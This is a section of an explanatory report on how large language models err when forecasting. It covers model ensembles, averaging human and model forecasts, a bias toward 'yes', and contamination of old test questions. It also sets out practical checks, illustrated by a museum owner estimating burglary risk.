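The best forecasters to combine are accurate ones whose errors differ. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) looked for the best way to use five forecasts per question. The best mix used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and a specially trained model, and taking all five forecasts from one model was never best. Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy on its own but was the hardest to replace, because its forecasts differed most from the others. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which the median forecast of twelve models was about as accurate as that of a human crowd.

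Averaging a person's forecast with a model's can be less accurate than using the model's alone. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), people and models ranked new business ventures by how well they expected them to do. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking correlated with the outcomes at 0.74, but averaging it with the best human's ranking reduced the correlation to 0.67. Working with a model while making a forecast may be more useful than averaging the two forecasts afterwards. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI assistance made people's forecasts more accurate even though the researchers had prompted the assistant to be overconfident.

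One of Spiro's results may be related to availability, although tournament scores do not measure it directly. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Most of these questions ask whether something will happen, and people write far more about things that happen than about things that don't. This reporting bias could explain the error, but so could a preference for the word "yes". Asking whether the event will fail to happen would help distinguish the two explanations. The probability of "yes" should then be too low if the model overestimates events, and still too high if it prefers the word.

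Spiro's correlation of 0.77 is weaker evidence of a shared bias, because two perfectly calibrated forecasters can make identical errors. They would do so if both gave the same ten events a 70% chance and seven happened.

### Checks a user can make

Suppose the owner of a small museum reads about a spectacular art theft and asks a model how likely a burglary is in the next year. The model's estimate is 15%.

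The owner should first ask the model which group of cases its estimate is based on, how common burglary is in that group, and what the source is. If police records show that thieves broke into 6 of 400 small museums last year, the base rate is 1.5%, and an estimate as high as 15% needs a good reason. This check targets availability most directly, because it replaces remembered thefts with a count that includes museums where nothing happened. It can still fail if the group is wrong. If this museum displays gold, and thieves broke into 3 of the 30 museums that do, 10% is a better starting point. The model may also get the base rate wrong, so the owner should open the source.

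The owner can then ask again in a new conversation, without mentioning the theft, and list the possible risks in a different order. If the answer falls to 6%, the story or the order probably accounted for much of the original estimate, although the owner would need to repeat each version a few times to rule out random variation. The check cannot reveal a bias that affects every version. For example, if the model learned about museums mostly from reports of thefts, 6% may still be four times too high.

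Another easy test is to ask about complementary events. The owner asks for the probability of at least one burglary and the probability of none, in separate conversations so that the model cannot subtract its first answer from 100%. If the answers are 15% and 92%, they add up to 107%, so at least one must be wrong. Answers of 15% and 85% would pass the test but could still be wrong, and so could answers rescaled to add up to 100%. When Jhang asked for the probabilities of three options together and rescaled them, the error fell slightly, but there was no confirmed improvement in how often the model picked the right option.

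Comparing past estimates with outcomes is the only one of these checks that measures accuracy directly, but it takes many cases. An owner can learn almost nothing from one museum in one year. An insurer that had collected estimates averaging 15% for 2,000 museums would expect about 300 burglaries, and if only 30 occurred, the estimates would clearly be too high. Even if the average were accurate, the estimates could be too high for some kinds of museum and too low for others, and results for one version of a model may not apply to the next.

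Testing a model on old questions is quicker but less reliable, because the model may have learned the outcomes in training. Spiro flagged 27% of the forecasting questions as probably affected, because all three models had answered them correctly with extreme confidence. Without those questions, the models' Brier scores (their average squared error) rose from 0.16–0.18 to 0.21–0.25, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Some of the flagged questions may just have been easy, so the true scores are probably in between.

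How accurate the estimate has to be depends on the decision. Suppose an alarm costs $500 a year and would halve the chance of a burglary. If a burglary would cost the museum $40,000, the alarm is worth buying when the chance is above 2.5%, so it matters whether the true figure is 1.5% or 15%. If a burglary would cost $400,000, the threshold is 0.25%. The owner should buy the alarm at either figure, and can rely on the model for this decision even though its number may be ten times too high.

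### Whether human-like errors should lower trust

One argument for giving human-like errors less weight is that people know a lot about them. Someone who understands availability can guess that a model will overestimate art thefts and underestimate dull losses such as water damage, and can check those estimates first. If the error always has the same direction and size, they can also correct for it. For example, a forecaster using one of Spiro's models could have lowered its probabilities for "yes". Unfamiliar errors, such as answering a plain question as if it were a riddle, are harder to prepare for.

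This advantage depends on the errors being as regular as they look, and Gemini's errors in Potash's tests were not. Research on people can also lead users to make the wrong correction. A user who expected current models to overrate conjunctions, as people do, and lowered Gemini's estimates to compensate would have made them worse.

The opposing argument is that human-like errors are harder to notice. When a model counts 110 balls out of 100, the mistake is obvious. But the museum owner has just read about the same kind of theft that fills the model's training data, so an estimate of 15% sounds about right. If many owners ask the same model, they may all make the same mistake, and comparing their answers will only reassure them. Spiro found no clear sign that forecasters on Metaculus had moved towards the models' errors after ChatGPT appeared. However, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting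 an effect of the size it estimated, and these forecasters are much more skilled than most users.

Predictable errors help an insurer or a hospital that tests a model systematically and compares its estimates with records. But the resemblance between the model's errors and human ones is a disadvantage for a person who judges an answer by whether it sounds plausible, because the same news stories may have shaped both the answer and the person's sense that it is plausible.
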